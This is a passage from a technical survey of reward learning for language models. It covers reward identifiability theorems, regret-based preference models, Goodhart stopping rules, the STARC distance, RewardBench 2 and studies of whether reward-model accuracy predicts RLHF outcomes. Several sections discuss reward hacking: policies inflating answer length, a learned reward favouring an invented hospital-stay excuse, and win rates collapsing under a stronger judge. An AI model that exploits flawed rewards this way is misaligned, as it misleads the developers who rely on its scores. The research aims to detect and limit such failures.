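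The proof generalises the offer. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, at least one of them, γ′, also differs from γ₃. The proof uses a reward S that consists only of shaping with γ′, so that S(s, a, s′) = γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With discount factor γ′, all policies have the same expected return under S, and the same is true under −S, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. With γ₃, the shaping no longer cancels. For a suitable Φ, some policies then have a higher expected return than others under S, and −S reverses their order, so the distance between the two rewards is 1.

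If γ′ is γ₁, the method's own model cannot distinguish S from −S, so the method may return S when −S is true, or −S when S is true. If γ′ is γ₂, people with rewards S and −S behave identically, so the method learns the same reward for both. For that reward to be within ε of both S and −S, the triangle inequality requires 2ε to be at least 1.

Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. By their definition, though, the angle between such rewards is 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. Even so, a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 would be close to useless. The result also bears on the agenda's question of whether loss grows smoothly or suddenly as two rewards become less similar. Soundness keeps the loss at most proportional to the distance, but the distance can jump from zero to 0.5 or more as soon as the assumed discount factor is slightly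 off.

A parallel theorem covers transition dynamics, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. For example, on a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three rightward moves. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for leftward moves, every action has the same expected reward under both functions. On a dry grid where every move succeeds, however, the first function favors going right and the second favors going left.

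Both constructions rely on large rewards that almost cancel. The offer's payments are about 200 times as large as its net value, and if the two discount factors were 0.990 and 0.989, the payments would have to be about 2,000 times as large as the net value. A method that could rule out such rewards might regain a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards this way, but warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward.

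### Comparisons driven by regret

In RLHF, the model of how people compare behaviour can be wrong. It usually assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards in each short clip (its partial return) and choose as Bradley–Terry predicts. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens if people instead judge the decisions in each clip and prefer the clip with less regret. A clip's regret is the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones.

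Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the second agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to return to where it started.

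If people compare by regret but the developer fits a reward function as if they compared by summed reward, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. For R1, this function equals R1 minus 1, giving −1 for staying in A or leaving B and 0 otherwise. In general, the optimal advantage differs from the true reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so its STARC distance from the true reward is zero, and the developer gets the right goal despite having the wrong theory of the labellers. In Knox and colleagues' tests, a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward, as one would expect when the immediate reward already identifies the best action.

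Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine what constant to add to every reward, which matters when a task can end. If the constant is too high, the agent can collect more reward by looping forever, and if it is too low, the agent may end the task when it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, each comparing two uses of the fitted function: training a policy on it as a reward, and taking the highest-scoring action. The two gave different results in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which did better. Extending the clips past the end of the task with zero-reward steps moved the constant closer to the right value. All the preferences were synthetic and followed the regret model, so the tests show what would happen if people compared clips that way.

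*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier study by the same group, provides the evidence that people's preferences follow regret. The regret model gave a higher probability to the choices people made, and it needed fewer labels to learn a good reward. But the task involved no chance, so the data cannot distinguish the regret model from one in which people also give credit for good luck.

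For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, partial return and regret predict the same choices, because the two answers being compared start from the same prompt and end the episode. In conversations, their predictions can differ. Developers have commonly trained each reply to maximise its own score, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one turn, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. Knox and colleagues offer the advantage interpretation as a more consistent account of the practice, but their experiments don't test whether labellers look ahead in a conversation.

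A developer can also try to change how people compare clips instead of correcting the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to do this: showing people each clip's partial return or regret, teaching them one of the models beforehand, and rewording the question. Showing the numbers and teaching the model both brought people's choices close to whichever model the researchers had picked. But only someone who already knows the true reward can provide the numbers, and the teaching failed for one of the models when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question is the easiest option, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. If a lesson can change the labels without changing the underlying reward, then labels collected without a lesson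 depend partly on how each person understood the question.

### When to stop training

A developer can also use a bound on a learned reward's error to decide when to stop optimising the reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) expresses the error as the angle θ between the two rewards' arrows in the space of visit counts. Skalse and Abate's distance is equivalent, since it equals sin(θ/2). R1 and R4 are 24 degrees apart in this space, compared with 18 on the simplified map used earlier.

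Training moves the policy through the polytope of visit counts. At first the policy can follow the learned arrow directly, and if θ is below 90 degrees, the true value rises as well. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face, which still raises the learned value but may lower the true one.

Suppose the next step of training goes in a direction at an angle φ to the learned arrow. The true arrow is at most θ from the learned one, so in the worst case it is φ + θ from the direction of travel. The true value can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. A developer can calculate cos φ without the true reward, from the gain in learned value and the distance moved. The rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

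[Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

where ηᵢ stands for the visit counts of πᵢ and ‖R̂‖ for the length of the learned arrow. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case.

A one-step example with three replies to an email illustrates the rule. The learned reward is slightly too high for long apologies, and θ is 6.6 degrees.

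| | True reward | Learned reward | Start | Stopping point | Full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | 1.1 | 0.9 | 33% | 48% | 0% |
| Long apology | 0.9 | 1.1 | 33% | 52% | 100% |
| Rude reply | −2 | −2 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Average true reward | | | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Training first eliminates the rude reply, which raises the true reward from 0 to about 1. After that, it can only replace short apologies with long ones. The direction of this change is 86.7 degrees from the direction of the learned reward. Adding 6.6 degrees gives 93.3, which is more than 90, so the rule stops training. If the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping here would have lost about 0.10 of true value.

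Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never fell when they used the rule with a correct θ. However, stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and the loss was smaller when θ was small.

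The rule is therefore most useful to someone who already knows that the learned reward is good. If the assumed θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. If a method can guarantee only that the distance is at most 0.5, then θ is 60 degrees, and training may move only in directions within 30 degrees of the learned arrow. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but this brings back the estimation noise seen in Reacher. In a large environment, the developer also has to estimate the visit counts, either from rollouts, which may be resource-intensive and noisy, or by approximately solving a system of linear equations.

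### How far the theorems reach

Most of this theory assumes finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. A chatbot cannot observe what its user knows or wants, and nobody could list the possible conversations. The results on partial identifiability also assume unlimited data, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues do not settle how much one can learn from a data set of a given size.

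Errors about the discount factor or the dynamics are harmless when a language model answers single prompts, but they matter when a developer learns rewards from long conversations or from agents that use tools. For single prompts, the main concern is whether labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The negative theorems are also a poor guide to how often learning fails. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a method is non-robust if it confuses a single pair of rewards, even if it would learn nearly every other reward correctly. They sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward probably belongs to some set, such as the simple rewards, and the method needs to be robust only within that set. They leave open whether human preferences belong to such a set.

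Experiments have found milder failures than the theorems allow. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. In the theorems' worst case, halving the error in the discount factor does not reduce the error in the learned reward. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, fully optimising the wrong reward never made the true reward fall from its peak, although the rewards were random mixtures and may not resemble the mistakes of a trained reward model. The theorems are more useful for showing what a guarantee would require. A more accurate estimate of someone's discount factor is not enough without an assumption about the reward itself, such as a limit on how large its cancelling parts can be.

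## Whether reward-model scores predict the trained language model

For a language model that answers single prompts, the STARC distance takes a simple form. Value-adjusted levelling replaces each reward with the advantage of an action over a fixed policy. Since nothing follows the answer, the value of the next state is zero, and the value of the prompt is the fixed policy's average reward on it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the formula reduces to

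c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)],

where Y is a random answer from the fixed policy. This is a derivation from the general formula, not a result in the STARC paper. The subtraction removes any term that depends only on the prompt, and S′-redistribution has nothing to act on because each answer leads to one certain outcome. Normalising and measuring then work as usual, with one divisor for all prompts.

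The table applies this to the three answers to the student's email, with the reference policy as the fixed policy.

| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | True, levelled | Learned, levelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite apology | 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Curt excuse | 49% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.79 |
| Invented hospital stay | 1% | −1 | 4.0 | −1.49 | 2.72 |

If the three answers count equally, the distance with the L2 norm is 1.84 out of a possible 2. If each answer counts in proportion to its probability under the reference policy, the distance is only 0.63. The larger distance is the better warning, because switching from the polite apology to the invented hospital stay raises the learned reward but drops the true value from the highest of the three answers to the lowest.

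Weighting every answer equally is easy when there are only three. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so a developer has to sample, most obviously from the reference policy. A sample of 50 answers would miss the invented hospital stay about 60% of the time. The estimated distance would then be zero, because the two rewards agree on the other two answers up to shift and scale. The formula is simple to compute, but it does not make the coverage problem any easier.

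The distance also requires a numerical true reward for every sampled answer, but people supply choices. Shang and colleagues give this as a main reason developers evaluate reward models by ranking accuracy, which needs only labels.

### How a ranking-accuracy benchmark is built

A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with good and bad answers to each, and measures how often a reward model scores a good answer highest. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept 1,865 of about 3,000 prompts after checking them. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. The team also checked that none of the prompts appeared in 20 tests that developers commonly use for finished language models. If the prompts overlapped, a high correlation between the benchmark and those tests could just mean that some models had seen the questions before.

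Most of the labels record whether an answer is correct rather than which answer someone preferred. For 475 prompts about facts, two language models judged each answer separately, and the team used the answer only if the models agreed. Another 160 prompts contain a precise instruction that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u. For 183 mathematics prompts, the team took a majority vote over many answers and then checked every example by hand. For 495 prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, the wrong answers are replies to a slightly altered prompt. The 450 safety prompts test whether the reward model prefers compliance or refusal when each is appropriate.

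Each of these prompts has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The remaining 102 prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. Their score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. No other part of the benchmark uses the size of reward differences. The final score is the unweighted average over the six groups.

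When Malik and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, the best reward model scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, an easier collection of pairs.

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models built for different organisations are not comparable, because whether a model should refuse a request depends on the product and on the rules of the organisation that runs it. He therefore disputes the assumption behind a single leaderboard, that everyone wants the same answers. His objection is weak for arithmetic and strongest for the safety prompts, although Malik and colleagues tried to avoid cases on which users disagree.

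### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling. They generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, let each of 113 reward models choose one answer per prompt, and graded the choices. The models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

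Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor PPO results. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models that did about as well as the version trained on comparisons.

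Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The model mismatch had the stronger effect, which persisted when the team changed the KL penalty. Other benchmarks showed the same contrast between best-of-N and PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and they advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

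The contrast makes sense because best-of-16 uses only the ranking of the answers and stays close to what the language model already writes. PPO also uses the size of the reward differences, and over many updates it can move the policy to answers that no benchmark contains. The correlation of 0.87 also comes from a very wide range of reward models. Such a correlation can be high even if the benchmark can't separate the best few, which are the ones a developer usually chooses among.

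*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly found that better RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and claims that its scores correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

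### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had found this gap earlier in a controlled experiment, reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then optimised one policy for each reward model. Treating each reward model in turn as the true reward, they measured how much the other policies raised it, as a share of the gain from training on it directly. If training on the true reward raises it by 0.8 and training on a flawed reward model raises it by 0.6, the share is 75%.

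Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation with the resulting policy's performance of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies, and choosing the most accurate one did not reliably give the best policy. For PPO, the mean reciprocal rank of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model was 0.52, about what it would be if that policy always ranked second.

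One simple theory predicts a much tighter link. Under the model of independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered, accuracy on random pairs determines what share of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true reward. If the accuracy is a, the share is

sin²(π(a − ½)), with π the usual 3.14….

The share is 35% at an accuracy of 0.7, 50% at 0.75 and 65% at 0.8. Wen and colleagues computed this relation numerically and found that some of their reward models were far from it. Optimising the other reward models caused almost no decline in true reward when the model with no flipped labels served as the truth, but optimising nearly any of them caused a clear decline when the model with 15% flipped labels did. The accuracies were roughly between 0.7 and 0.8 in both cases. Independent noise cannot cause such a decline, so some of the errors were systematic, and accuracy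 does not distinguish systematic errors from independent noise.

Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most of the measures they tried, including rank correlations like those other researchers compute over whole trajectories. The best pairs for predicting best-of-N results combined an average and a poor answer, while the best pairs for predicting PPO results combined a very good and an average answer. That fits reinforcement learning's tendency to move towards the top of the scale.

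Surprisingly, taking the test answers from the language model that the team was going to optimise made no consistent difference. But the model gave those answers before training, and the coverage argument concerns the answers it gives afterwards.

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. With each RewardBench 2 example split into pairs, one model chose correctly in 87.9% of pairs and the other in 88.5%. Each then provided the reward for training the same language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the slightly more accurate reward model caused the policy's test scores to collapse, while the policy trained with the other improved.

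Lai and colleagues suspected that the reward models often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user who froze during a presentation receives one kind answer and one clinical answer, and the reward model correctly picks the kind one but gives that answer's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists. On RewardBench 2, the reward model behind the collapse gave reasons that did not match a reference explanation for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the other reward model.

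A stricter score, which counted a verdict as correct only if its reason also matched a reference explanation, had a correlation of 0.92 with the trained models' average results, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The 0.92 correlation is tentative because it comes from about seven reward models, few enough for a single collapse to dominate the result. Gemini 3 Pro also both supplied the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. The method does not apply to a conventional reward model, which outputs only a number.

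### Reward variance and the speed of learning

All of these tests assign a fixed quality to a reward model. A deeper objection is that no such quality exists, because the effect of a reward depends on the policy that learns from it. The argument starts with the way policies learn. PPO and related algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises the average learned reward. In the simplest case every answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, the logit of answer y then changes at the rate

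π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average reward. The second factor is the levelled reward from the one-step distance, with the current policy in the role of the fixed policy.

Suppose the policy gives the polite apology and the curt excuse half the time each. With rewards of 1 and 0, the apology's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With rewards of 1 and 0.98, the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both pairs of rewards rank the answers correctly, but learning begins 50 times more slowly with the second pair.

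Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, develop a theory of this effect. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the average of (r(y) − V)² over the policy's answers, where V is the average reward of those answers. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent answers. Multiplying a reward by 50 multiplies its variance by 2,500, so comparing variances makes sense only when the rewards are on a common scale. Even on that scale, a reward can have low variance if it differs mostly between answers that the policy hardly ever gives.

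Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least a constant times

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, and the actual time may rise by more. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. The hard part of the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

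An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Even if it ranks every answer correctly, training can take arbitrarily long if it scores all the likely answers almost the same. Suppose another reward model gives one good answer a very high score and ranks the other 999 possible answers in the wrong order. It would order only 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet it could raise the true reward quickly if the policy sometimes gives the good answer.

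The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one policy often gives good answer A but almost never gives good answer B, and a second policy does the reverse. If one reward model singles out A and another singles out B, each policy learns quickly from the reward model that favors the answer it often gives and hardly at all from the other, so no single ranking of the two reward models can be right for both policies.

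Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing how they ranked the answers.

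| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
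| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass over the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

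The negative correlations arise partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfect reward model with low variance, as they acknowledge. Among the five learned rewards, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together from the bottom row to the top, so those five alone can't show which of the two matters. The compressed reward is stronger evidence because it differs from the true reward only in how far apart the answers' scores are.

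A second experiment trained several starting policies with four published reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the starting policy. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in learned reward, but not the largest gain in true reward. With high variance, a policy learns faster to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

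### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues, from the same group at Princeton, ask which individual errors matter. In their theory, an answer's logit again changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − V), so it falls if the answer's learned reward is below the average, V. Since V only rises during exact training, an answer that starts below average stays below average. Scoring a poor answer at −0.9 instead of −0.3 therefore usually has little effect, provided that learning about better answers doesn't also make the poor one more likely. An error on a very unlikely answer also has little effect at first, because π(y) is tiny. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign.

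Other errors are beneficial. In their example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy initially gives the best answer a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 29%, and each of 70 bad ones 1%. The average reward is about −0.46. The logit of the best answer rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.46, or about 0.015, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.29 × 1.26, or about 0.36. The mediocre answer's logit rises 25 times as fast, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of the best answer falls.

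In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, such a policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and then stalled, because once nearly every answer is the same, each factor in the rate is either close to zero or multiplied by something close to zero. But if the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long when the best answer is rare enough at the start.

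That theorem assumes the answers are unrelated, so raising the probability of one does not directly change the logit of another. In a language model, a good answer and a mediocre answer often share most of their content. Shang and colleagues show that the mediocre answer need not be an obstacle when the two are similar, and that it can be a worse obstacle when they are opposed. Experiments are needed to determine how often real answers cause a long stall.

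Harmful errors also come in two forms. The familiar one is giving a bad answer a higher learned reward than the best answer, which leads to reward hacking. The other is giving a bad answer a middling learned reward. The policy will eventually move away from that answer, but training can stall on it if the initial policy produces it often.

Shang and colleagues looked for the second kind in a task where a program computes the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints, using either partial credit (half a point for each satisfied constraint) or an all-or-nothing reward (one point only for satisfying both). When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some of these cases, though, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When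 the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

### Harm-aware accuracy

The categories suggest a correction to ranking accuracy. Normally a reward model fails an example if any rejected answer scores at least as high as the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy forgives the mistake if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It is the share of examples that satisfy

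max r(x, rejected) < max{r(x, preferred), V̄(x)},

where the maximum on the left covers all the rejected answers and V̄(x) is the average learned reward of several answers that the policy gives to x.

Suppose V̄(x) is 0.5 and the preferred answer scores 0.1. If the rejected answer scores 0.3, the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but the example still counts as a success because training will make both answers less likely. If the rejected answer scores 0.7 instead, the example counts as a failure because training will make that answer more likely. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy, as the theory requires. Measuring this accuracy also requires samples from the policy, but generating them takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

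To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each with 13 reward models and three runs per combination. They again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward, both to score the trained policies and to label the examples for measuring accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the attainable gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Weighting examples by the probability of their answers did not consistently help, although in theory, errors on improbable answers are benign.

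Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.55 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a single result in this test is weak evidence that either measure works. The better argument for harm-aware accuracy is that similar trends appeared with other prompts, with a different reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model as the judge. Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. They suggest that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers, and that rankings carry too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to do very well.

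| Study | Optimisation | Reward models | Standard of success | Correlation with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | about 7 | Standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
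| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7, including the truth | ArmoRM | −0.51 to −0.28 |

These figures measure different quantities. Wen and colleagues varied only the share of flipped labels, so their reward models shared a base model and training prompts, and accuracy reflected much of the difference between them. Shang and colleagues used published reward models with different origins, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The selection in Razin and colleagues' experiment favoured a low correlation, for the reason they give. Still, both best-of-N results are higher than all the reinforcement-learning results, and Wen and colleagues found the same difference when they used the same reward models for both methods.

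The experiments that treat a reward model's scores as the truth share the main weakness of Gao and colleagues' gold reward, so they may understate how often high-scoring output has faults that people would notice. Lai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by grading their policies on standard tests, some of which have known answers.

### Fast learning and safe optimisation

Shang and colleagues criticise EPIC and STARC for ignoring optimisation. They correctly argue that two rewards can order all policies identically and still differ in how fast a policy learns from them, and that a reward that orders policies wrongly can speed up learning. This doesn't refute the distances, because they have a different purpose. A sound distance gives an upper bound on how much true value could be lost by relying on the learned reward, whatever the optimiser does, while a learning-speed measure estimates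 how much true reward a particular policy will gain in a short run.

The theory of reward variance addresses the first question. Razin and colleagues say that their comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models applies to the common practice of training for only a few passes over the prompts. In longer runs on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, which leaves less room for unfamiliar answers. Selecting a reward model by variance alone risks choosing the one whose errors the policy learns fastest.

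"Benign" likewise means benign for a limited time. Let T be the training time, B the length of the longest feature vector that the policy uses to describe an answer, and Δ the largest reward error. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on a set of unlikely answers shift the policy's probabilities by at most ε if the set's initial probability is no more than

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

With B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows the set a probability of at most about one in a million at T = 1, but only about four in 100 billion at T = 2. Doubling the training time can therefore remove the guarantee for an error that was provably harmless at T = 1. Similarly, in the earlier example, halving the KL penalty made a flaw found in one in 10,000 reference answers dangerous.

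For a short run from a known policy, the evidence favours measuring either reward variance together with accuracy, or harm-aware accuracy, on the prompts and policy that the developer will use. Ordinary accuracy suits best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. For strong optimisation, or for a reward that others will reuse, the relevant measures are both a sound distance with adequate coverage and accuracy on the optimised policy's answers.

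The beneficial error shows how sharply the two kinds of measure can differ. If the best, mediocre and bad answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and learned rewards of 1, −1 and −1, a policy trained on the learned reward may reach the best answer much sooner than one trained on the true reward. But replacing the mediocre answer with a bad one lowers the true reward by 1.8, or 90% of its range, without changing the learned reward. This doesn't affect a developer who trains until the policy gives the best answer, but if the same learned reward is later used to rank answers to a prompt for which the best answer is unavailable, it will score the mediocre answer no higher than the bad ones.

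## Comparing rewards when the true reward is unknown

EPIC, STARC and the other distances need a true reward to measure against, but nobody has one for most uses of a language model. Developers can instead compare a learned reward with a more carefully made reward function, with other learned rewards or with people's rankings of behaviour. They can also examine what raises and lowers the learned reward's scores.

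### Stand-in rewards

Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward function once, using a limited number of values of the true reward, then comparing every later reward model with the stand-in. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality guarantees that each model's distance from the stand-in differs from its distance from the true reward by at most ε.

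The guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose the standard versions of the stand-in and the true reward have a correlation of 0.9, which is an EPIC distance of 0.22. If the standard versions of the learned reward and the stand-in have a correlation of 0.95, their distance is 0.16. The learned reward is then at most 0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38 from the true reward, which guarantees only that their correlation is at least 0.71.

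A stand-in is even less reliable for ranking reward models. Suppose the stand-in is within ε = 0.1 of the true reward. A model at distance 0.20 from the stand-in is then between 0.10 and 0.30 from the true reward, and a model at 0.35 is between 0.25 and 0.45. These ranges overlap, so the second model could be closer to the true reward. The order is certain only if the two models' distances from the stand-in differ by more than 2ε.

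All of this requires knowing ε, which a developer who has only human labels cannot measure. A stand-in for the true reward may also make the same mistakes as the reward models if it is trained on the same labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against small reward models and evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. They then repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from their starting point. The larger reward model had overrated the policies, even though it was more accurate on held-out pairs than any of the small ones.

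### Agreement among reward models

Without a stand-in for the true reward, developers can still compare reward models with each other. If two reward models are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward. Agreement doesn't show that either model is close to the true reward, because two identical reward models can both be wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger clusters of reward models are more likely to be right, but this depends on the models making different mistakes.

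Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far this holds. They pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. At the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. A reward model's top-scoring output also received higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that didn't, so models from the same run shared some overestimates.

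Averaging five reward models improved best-of-N sampling for summaries, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Summaries selected using the average of five such models beat the starting policy's output in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% when all five models came from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a typical single model.

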